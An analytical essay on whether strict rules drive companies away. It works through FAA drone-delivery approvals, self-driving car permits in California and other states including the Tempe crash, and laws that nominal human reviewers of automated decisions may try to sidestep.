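To get FAA approval to fly its drone beyond line of sight, Amazon had to show that sensors on the drone could replace a person watching from the ground. It gave the FAA test data and information on the system's design, operation and maintenance, then flew the drone near planes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched. The approval removed the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but a remote pilot is still in charge, monitoring and controlling the flight through instruments. Amazon says the pilot doesn't watch live video.

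Drone delivery has grown quickly since then. On 29 May 2026 Walmart (2026) announced its millionth drone delivery, with 66 stores taking part, and reported that 40% of the total had come in a single quarter. By late August its total was close to two million, according to Exame, which implies roughly 10,000 deliveries a day since the announcement. Amazon was by then making thousands of deliveries a day in seven states and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times its existing coverage.

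Walmart's plans are similarly large. sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026), a press release, describes a network of more than 270 Wing sites by 2027. In November Walmart agreed to add 300 sites run by Zipline, an expansion that Ohlemeier (2026) describes as multi-year in *Walmart Expands Nation’s Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*. These are announcements, and drone companies have missed targets before. Drones also still make only a tiny share of deliveries. Exame cites an estimate that Amazon delivers almost 20 million packages a day in the United States, so even 5,000 drone deliveries a day would be about one in 4,000.

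This growth came while Part 107 was still in force, because large companies had obtained permission to fly outside it. Getting that permission is expensive, and the FAA's 2026 update lists only seven drone operators with air-carrier certificates. A small company that can't afford certification still has to keep its drones in sight. Exceptions can reduce the pressure to move abroad, but they make domestic competition less equal when only large companies can get them.

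### Amazon's slower progress in Europe

Amazon's British service opened only in May 2026, almost ten years after the testing agreement, which suggests that American rules were not the main obstacle. At the launch in Darlington, in northern England, Amazon could make up to 10 flights an hour and 100 deliveries a day on weekdays, with an operator tracking the drones on screens, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had people come just to see it'*. On 10 November Amazon announced that the CAA had authorised longer flights and flights over urban areas. Hits Radio's *Drone deliveries expand to 8,000 homes in Darlington* reports that this expanded the service from 600 customers to about 8,000 households.

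Safety approval was only one cause of the delay in Darlington. FLYING, citing the *Telegraph*, describes a dispute with a local model-aircraft club and an objection from the Ministry of Defence, which called the drones a significant risk to flight safety. The local council gave only temporary permission for the launch site because it lacked evidence about noise. Amazon cut its planned flights from 21 an hour to 10.

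Amazon had also planned to start drone deliveries in Italy by the end of 2024. It completed initial trials there but dropped the plan at the end of 2025. Its spokesperson praised the aviation regulators and blamed the "broader business regulatory framework", without specifying which rules. This suggests that favorable aviation rules weren't enough.

Permission to fly beyond line of sight did not keep Amazon in College Station, Texas, one of Prime Air's first two American locations. Residents compared the noise of an earlier drone model to chain saws and leaf blowers, and Amazon agreed to limit its flights. It left the city in August 2025, more than a year after the FAA had granted the permission.

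### Part 108 and the end of continuous watching

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond line of sight. Companies would no longer need to seek individual waivers and exemptions from rules meant for other kinds of flying. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) reports that the rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, at heights of up to 400 feet.

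The proposal moves most oversight from the individual flight to the company and its equipment. The drone must have approved technology for avoiding other aircraft. The FAA must approve the area where the company wants to operate, and flights must start from sites with controlled access. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), operators must train staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against hackers, and some employees need a government security check. A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate outside services such as drone traffic management.

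People would still supervise the flights. Under the proposal, each company would have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators who can step in when a flight goes wrong. But one person could oversee several drones, so the cost of supervision per delivery would fall as the technology improved. The training and paperwork would be closer to fixed costs, though a small company might still prefer them to the expense of becoming an air carrier.

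Part 108 would also shift part of the burden to pilots of crewed aircraft. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except in places such as the approaches to airports. More than half of the comments in the first consultation addressed this change, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Private pilots have reason to object, since they would have to either buy the broadcasting equipment or avoid drones that are very hard to see.

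President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish the final rule by 1 February 2026, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed it. The FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress set a deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review on 3 December, according to AVweb.

The wait itself can also deter investment. Keller Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, complained that investors won't put money into drones if they can't tell what the rules will be, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He has an interest in a quick and favourable rule, but the point seems right. A company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that keeps being delayed. The Transportation Department replied that it had taken longer to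 avoid locking the industry into technology that might soon be out of date.

### Did caution cost the country its drone industry?

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on shutting down AI systems, have used drones as a warning. In July 2026, Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* cited "America's lack of a commercial drone industry" as an example of what excessive caution does. It argued that the United States imposed years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The article gives no figures for this and doesn't distinguish between testing, using and making drones.

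The claim is partly right for testing. Amazon took some of its work to Canada and Britain because the FAA was slow or unwilling to approve it, and Google may have chosen Australia for a similar reason.

The claim that line-of-sight rules pushed drone delivery out of the United States is out of date. By the summer of 2026, Walmart's customers alone were receiving about 10,000 drone deliveries a day. Long-distance drone deliveries are legal with FAA permission, though the wait for it can be long. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, therefore overstates the restriction when he tells Reason that delivering blood by drone to a far-off village, as happens in Africa, is illegal in America.

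American customers did wait, and some of the wait was probably unnecessary. The FAA could have allowed more testing over empty land in 2014. But the technology wasn't ready. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, more than a year after the FAA had accepted the company's obstacle-avoidance system. In February 2026, another lost its GPS signal and clipped an apartment building near Dallas, though nobody was hurt. Amazon counted 170,000 safe flights, but if its systems still failed in these ways in 2025 and 2026, flying without someone watching the drone in 2016 would have been much riskier.

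China did win in drone manufacturing. DJI, based in Shenzhen, dominates the world market for camera drones. Part 107 doesn't explain this well, because it regulates drone pilots, not manufacturers. An American who buys a DJI drone has to keep it in sight, just like someone who buys an American one. DJI also released its popular Phantom drone in 2013, three years before Part 107. And people mostly fly camera drones within sight anyway.

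Price is a better explanation. DJI could draw on Shenzhen's electronics suppliers and sell in very large numbers, which let it keep cutting prices. 3D Robotics, a Californian rival, launched a camera drone in 2015 and stopped making them the following year, after it failed to match DJI's prices and had trouble with its own product. GoPro, another Californian company, left the drone business in 2018. It blamed thin margins in a very competitive market and what it called a hostile regulatory environment in Europe and the United States. Regulation may therefore have contributed by shrinking the market, but it would have shrunk the market for DJI too, and it can't explain why DJI's drones were cheaper.

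The pattern across the industry also counts against Reason's account. The line-of-sight rule affected delivery most, yet American companies such as Wing, Zipline and Amazon are strong in delivery. The rule barely affected camera drones, a market that American companies lost to China.

The analogy with the kill switch bill is also weak because a company builds a kill switch once, while the line-of-sight rule took up a pilot's time on every flight. The drone case would be a better warning about a law that required a person to watch every session of an AI agent, because such a law would also stop one worker from supervising ten sessions at once. It is also a fair warning about slow approval for testing, because testing is easier to move abroad than a service to American customers. California's proposals to regulate AI models during training would raise the same problem if they applied only to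 work done in the state.

Thierer also argues that American law doesn't govern Chinese AI systems, so a mandate could put American developers at a disadvantage. That is doubtful for sales within the United States, where the bill would probably cover a large Chinese company too, much as Part 107 covers Americans who fly Chinese drones. His argument is stronger for sales in other countries, where the mandate might apply only to the American company.

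## What did self-driving car companies do when states required permits and human drivers?

The FAA's drone rules apply throughout the United States, but each state sets its own rules for testing self-driving cars. A company that dislikes California's rules can truck its cars to Arizona and test them there the next day. Uber did this in 2016, after California rejected its argument that its cars didn't need a permit because people supervised them. Tesla still offers its system in California as driver assistance, which needs no permit. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, got the permits, and by September 2026 it was giving about 51,000 driverless rides a day in the state.

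### Where driver assistance ends

Regulators and engineers grade driving automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering association. Level 0 is no automation and Level 5 is a car that can drive itself anywhere. Most legal disputes concern the levels in between:

- **Level 2:** The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- **Level 3:** The system does all the driving under stated conditions. The person can stop watching but has to take over when the system asks.
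- **Level 4:** The system needs nobody to take over, but works only within limits, such as a mapped area or good weather.

California law calls a vehicle autonomous if its technology can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It exempts driver assistance, so a Level 2 car needs no special permit. At Level 3 and above, a company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without a safety driver, and a third to offer the vehicles to the public. To get and keep the permit for testing with a safety driver, it must train its drivers, report crashes, and report each year how often the driver or the system switched the automation off.

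A prototype doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its developer wants it to drive itself eventually, but until it can, someone has to watch it as closely as they would a Level 2 car. Uber and California disagreed about whether to classify such a car by its intended abilities or its current ones.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. Each car had an operator in the driver's seat. That day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*, the DMV wrote that the launch would have been legal with a permit.

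Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars could not drive without monitoring and so were not autonomous under the law. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which thousands of Californians drove without a permit, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

The argument that human supervision exempted Uber's cars was weak. According to a California DMV notice, the testing rules in force since September 2014 were for cars with a human driver present, so exempting those cars would have left the rules applying to almost nothing. Levandowski's comparison with Tesla was better, although Uber's cars turned corners and stopped at traffic lights on their own, which Autopilot couldn't do in 2016. Tesla's software can now do both, so his complaint that California treats similar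 technology unequally is stronger than when he made it.

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It said it had issued them improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles, and it invited Uber to apply for a permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Uber sent the cars to Arizona instead.

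Digital Trends reported that the permit cost $150, so the fee can't explain the move. Uber may have disliked having to report its crashes and its system's failures. Arizona required neither a permit nor an application. A 2015 order by its governor mainly required that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

All 16 cars left, a clear case of relocation, but few companies seem to have followed Uber. The California Attorney General (2016) told Uber that 20 other companies had obtained permits, and by January 2019 the DMV had approved 62. Permit counts overstate testing, since a company can hold a permit and never use it. Still, Uber itself got a California permit within about three months and prepared to resume testing in San Francisco, while keeping its Arizona programme.

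### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

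The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected the woman about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait for a second in case of a false alarm. By then braking could not have prevented the crash, and the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.

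The design relied on the operator to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. She had driven the same route 73 times without trouble. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, among the contributing factors.

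The NTSB found that Uber had done too little to keep its operators alert. Uber had reduced its oversight cost in two ways. Until the autumn of 2017 each car had carried two people, but Uber removed one so that it could run more cars. It also rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's.

The NTSB said that insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before any testing.

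The report doesn't establish that the woman would have lived if Uber had accepted California's rules. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, and Uber already had, on paper, a three-week training course and a ban on using phones. A careful reviewer might have questioned the removal of the second operator, or might have approved the application. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had compared how well different states' rules worked. But by moving, Uber shifted the risk of its tests to people in a state that hadn't asked how the company would manage it.

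### Tesla's two labels

Tesla has California's permit for testing with a safety driver, but in 2025 it logged no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). It had logged 562 miles in total since 2016. Tesla owners in California nevertheless use "Full Self-Driving" every day. Tesla classifies this feature as driver assistance and tells owners to supervise it, so the company doesn't have to report the feature's failures under the state's testing programme. Federal regulators do collect reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems.

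In July 2025 Tesla began offering what it called robotaxi rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each car has a human driver using Full Self-Driving, and the state treats the business as a chauffeur service. Tesla therefore avoids the driverless permits but has to pay a driver for every ride. This arrangement isn't clearly arbitrage, because a human driver still protects passengers and pedestrians. That protection could exist in name only if drivers stopped paying attention, much as an office worker might approve a computer's decisions without reading them.

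Tesla's label has another disadvantage for the company. Under rules the DMV proposed in 2025, a company would need 50,000 miles of autonomous driving in California with a safety driver before it could apply to test without one. Tesla's customers have driven far more than that, but their miles evidently don't count, since the official total is still 562. The requirement isn't large for a company of Tesla's size, since fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would meet it in ten days.

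Tesla disputes the need for minimum mileages and for testing on California's roads. It reasonably argues that miles driven elsewhere are some evidence of whether its software is safe. It has also called the reporting requirements "overly burdensome", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has complained about the state's long approval process. But a DMV spokesperson told reporters in February 2026 that Tesla had not applied for any further permits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said that the regulators were ready and Tesla was not. He seems to be right so far, because the DMV can't have delayed applications that Tesla hadn't submitted.

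The DMV also challenged how Tesla described its software to customers. After a 2025 hearing, an administrative judge found "Autopilot" a deceptive name for a driver-assistance feature, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla's Autonomous Ambitions* (2026). Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars there. The ruling didn't require Tesla to get more permits, but it made it harder for the company to present the same product as automated to buyers and as supervised to regulators.

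Texas lets companies certify their own systems, and there Tesla has, by contrast, certified that its vehicles meet Level 4, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Certifies Model Y For Autonomous Taxi Use In Texas*. The software in its Texas robotaxis may differ from what Californians use, but in both states Tesla's own description of its system largely determines which rules apply.

Even with easy permission, Tesla's Texas robotaxi programme started small, with around 40 vehicles about eight months after its launch in Austin. It has since grown, mainly through the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had that many Cybercabs on the state's list of autonomous vehicles by late November 2026, although riders had logged only 518 of them. Tesla can't offer this car in California as driver assistance, because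 a person inside has no way to drive it. To carry paying passengers there in Cybercabs, it will need the permits it has so far avoided.

### Companies that took the permits

Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles in California and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when the state let it charge for driverless rides. It had already opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. California's rules may have delayed its service there by as much as three years, although the technology also improved in that time and San Francisco is harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs.

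California has since become Waymo's largest market. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, compared with over 500 in Phoenix and over 300 in Austin (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). More than half of Waymo's cars were therefore in the state with the stricter rules. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, three of them in California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

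These figures make it hard to argue that strict permit rules kept Waymo from succeeding. But they don't show that the permits caused its success, since California also has large, wealthy cities and Waymo's headquarters. Waymo led Tesla in early 2026 in Austin, where both companies had easy access, which suggests that the quality of the technology mattered more than the rules.

Waymo now carries customers without a driver in the car, but its remote staff still help cars that stop. They did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every 100 rides. This is much cheaper than putting a driver in every car. California's permit system allowed Waymo to make the change after testing, but a law that permanently required a driver would have prevented it.

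The permits may have helped to win trust, partly because the state publishes the companies' data, so anyone worried about the cars can check whether they are improving. Waymo reported 201 collisions in that quarter, counting every contact, however minor. Its rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published figures in this format. The state has no comparable record for Tesla's supervised rides.

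But permits don't guarantee safety. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had California's approval when one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The DMV suspended its permits that month and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Permits are still worth taking seriously, because they let the state remove an unsafe operator without waiting for a court case.

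The system may also have reduced competition. In February 2026 only three companies had permits to operate driverless vehicles commercially in California, and only Waymo ran a large robotaxi service. A start-up would struggle to pay for close to 13 million test miles, although the DMV proposed a much lower minimum.

Uber once left California over a $150 permit but has chosen to start its newest robotaxi service there. It sold its own self-driving unit after the Tempe crash and now works with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. In June 2026, it planned to launch in the Bay Area later that year and in Houston by mid-2027, according to Gil (2026), in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*.

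### Did laxer states tighten their rules?

Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing when Uber began driving in Pittsburgh. Its transport department published some in July 2018, within four months of the Tempe crash, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance asked for either a second person in the car or extra training for the driver. Companies didn't have to apply for the state's permit, but all six that were testing there did, and each had to send more information before getting it. The department believed that the companies valued its approval. This is some of the best evidence that companies see a benefit in getting permission, though they may also have expected a compulsory rule if they didn't apply.

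Arizona responded to the crash mainly by punishing Uber. Its governor suspended the company's testing eight days later, but in November 2019 any other company could still test the way Uber had. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor had ordered companies that tested with nobody in the car to submit a written safety statement, though the state had no process for verifying the statements. Uber never submitted one because companies with an operator in the car didn't have to. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of that order into law but didn't adopt the expert review that the NTSB had recommended.

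Texas used to require no state permission, but a law passed in 2025 requires companies to certify their vehicles. That is stricter than before but still much weaker than California's rule, and it wasn't a direct response to one accident. Nevada has been more cautious. Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, and in August 2026 the state regulator allowed 10, with a 45 mph speed limit and no airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*).

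California has also tightened its rules, so the gap between it and the laxer states may not have narrowed. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the car was in a collision, and repeated violations can lead to a smaller fleet or the loss of a permit. Teslarati's *California hits Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi driverless cars with new law* points to earlier enforcement problems, such as a 2025 case in which an officer saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could only notify the company.

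New federal rules could make it easier to deploy cars without manual controls, according to *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026). That would help the Cybercab in every state, but federal regulators traditionally set vehicle standards and leave vehicle operation to the states. Unless Congress changes that division, Tesla would still need California's permits to run Cybercabs there.

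## Can a company escape regulation by adding a nominal human reviewer?

Uber argued in 2016 that its self-driving cars needed no permit because people were supervising them. Some laws on automated decisions are open to a similar argument because they apply only when a machine decides alone or nearly alone. A lender whose software rejects loan applications could pay someone to click "confirm" on each rejection, then claim that a person made the decision. If that claim succeeds, the law no longer applies to the lender, even though applicants' chances of getting a loan haven't changed.

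Adding a nominal reviewer can save a company money. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 people a year, and anyone rejected by software alone has a legal right to have a person reconsider the case. If 3% use that right and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 150 hours of staff time. Having an employee confirm all 10,000 rejections at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, but the 300 people who would have had a proper review don't get one.

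Other laws, such as the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, require effective oversight no matter how the company divides the work between people and software. Under these laws, if a reviewer approves everything, that is evidence of a violation.

### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then usually let the person contest the result and obtain human intervention.

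The EU's data protection authorities don't read "solely" in Article 22 so literally that one human click would exempt a company. Under their guidelines, revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court wasn't convinced that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how qualified they were.

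Baum and Laux still consider the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR weaker than the AI Act's, because someone who approves everything can satisfy a requirement that a human be present. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside Article 22. They also point to the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim human involvement without specifying what the person did.

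A company can also leave the human decision to another organisation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that counting only the bank's decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank often couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

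The SCHUFA judgment makes a nominal reviewer much less useful for avoiding regulation, because a bank employee's signature doesn't reduce the score's influence. The threshold for strong reliance on a score remains unclear. A bank that refuses 95% of low scorers is probably relying strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60% after examining their income may not be.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so a nominal reviewer no longer helps. It also allows companies to automate most significant decisions without one of the old justifications, if they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies have less reason to fake human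 review now that they can legally automate more decisions.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require human oversight. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

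A human decision-maker can still take a tool outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law applies to an employer that ranks applicants by giving the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and education 30% each. It probably doesn't apply if the weights are 33% for the score, 34% for experience and 33% for education, although the shortlist may hardly change.

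Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined what they had made public in the law's first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and obtained two more audits by emailing the employers, for a confirmed total of 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a public audit and 12 had a notice.

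The missing documents don't prove that the other employers evaded the law. Some may have had no such tool, sent their notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Others may have broken the law because they didn't know about it, were still looking for an auditor or had decided to keep an audit private. A nominal reviewer could explain only the cases where an employer decided that its tool was out of scope, and some of those employers were surely right. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

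Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That is withdrawal rather than arbitrage, and it suggests the law changed at least one employer's behavior.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. An audit compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance*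 puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Some of the missing audits were therefore probably completed and then withheld.

The number of public audits has since grown, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports by early November 2024. But official scrutiny was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, whose staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published bias audits. The city department had reviewed the same audits and identified one. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. A department that missed most of the potential problems in published audits was unlikely to catch an employer that had published nothing because it wrongly declared itself exempt.

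Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and plans for 71 more staff. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from avoiding liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming their technology. But the hiring law's definition hasn't changed, so employers still decide first whether the law covers them.

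### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems in the listed high-risk fields, such as hiring and credit, if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. To qualify, a system must be intended for at least one of these purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
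- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report;
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and give that documentation to national authorities on request. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. If an authority disagrees with the provider, it can require the provider to treat the system as high-risk, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules.

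Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't help a company much, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. Sellers can more easily avoid high-risk status if a tool doesn't profile people, such as one that summarises legal precedents for a judge. The seller might call the summary preparatory, although a busy judge may rely on it without reading the precedents.

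### Software that a doctor can check

In American medicine, a professional's ability to check software can exempt it from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the exemption covers software that gives health professionals recommendations and lets them independently review the basis for each one, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images, or signals such as heart tracings, doesn't qualify. An app that tells patients which drug to take would generally count as a device, but software that gives a doctor the same advice, with reasons, might not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review exempt software before hospitals start using it.

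This exemption is better designed than one that depends on a human's presence. To qualify, a seller has to explain where its recommendations come from, which makes a proper review easier. But the seller doesn't have to show that doctors read the explanation, and busy doctors may not read it.

The FDA made the exemption easier to use in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. Under the revised guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still doesn't qualify, because the doctor has no time to check it. The change spares doctors from lists padded with poor alternatives, though a single answer is probably easier to accept without much thought.

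California has put a separate duty on hospitals and clinics that use the software. A 2026 law, AB 1979, bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### California's law on firing

California's No Robo Bosses Act deals with nominal review more directly. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

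If a manager merely clicks "confirm", the employer might not have relied "solely" on the system, but the duty to corroborate would still apply. The Act doesn't define "primarily", though, so an employer could claim that the score was one factor among several. The duty is also weaker than PYMNTS suggests when it reports that a manager must have other evidence, such as performance reviews. The wording that the National Law Review quotes lets the reviewer use the data behind the system's output as well, so if the attendance records are wrong, the reviewer could easily confirm the mistake.

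Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The 2026 Act doesn't stop an employer from letting software reject job applicants.

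Other state rules do cover hiring, and they differ in how much influence a tool must have before they apply. The table draws on the National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. The last column is an assessment, because courts have barely begun to interpret these rules.

| Rule | In force | The tool must | Could a nominal reviewer avoid it? |
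| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Replace or substantially replace human decision-making | Only if regulators don't check the reviewer's role |
| Connecticut AI law | 1 October 2026 | Be a "substantial factor" in the decision | Probably not |
| Colorado automated decisions law | 1 January 2027 | "Materially influence" the decision | Probably not |
| California civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | Facilitate the decision | No |

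California's privacy regulations exempt a tool if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that meets those conditions arguably deserves the exemption.

### Do reviewers change decisions?

Even a reviewer with all those powers may not improve the decisions. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about humans in the loop that makes a system look better than it is. Their paper is mainly an argument about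 language and presents no new data on reviewers, though it proposes surveys of how often reviewers override AI.

The best numbers they cite come from Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people combined with AI performed significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining the two hurt performance where the AI was better than the people and helped where it wasn't. The reviewers did affect the results. If they had accepted every answer from a better AI, the pair would have done exactly as well as the AI, so they must have overridden some correct answers. A law that makes people review a very accurate system could therefore make its decisions worse.

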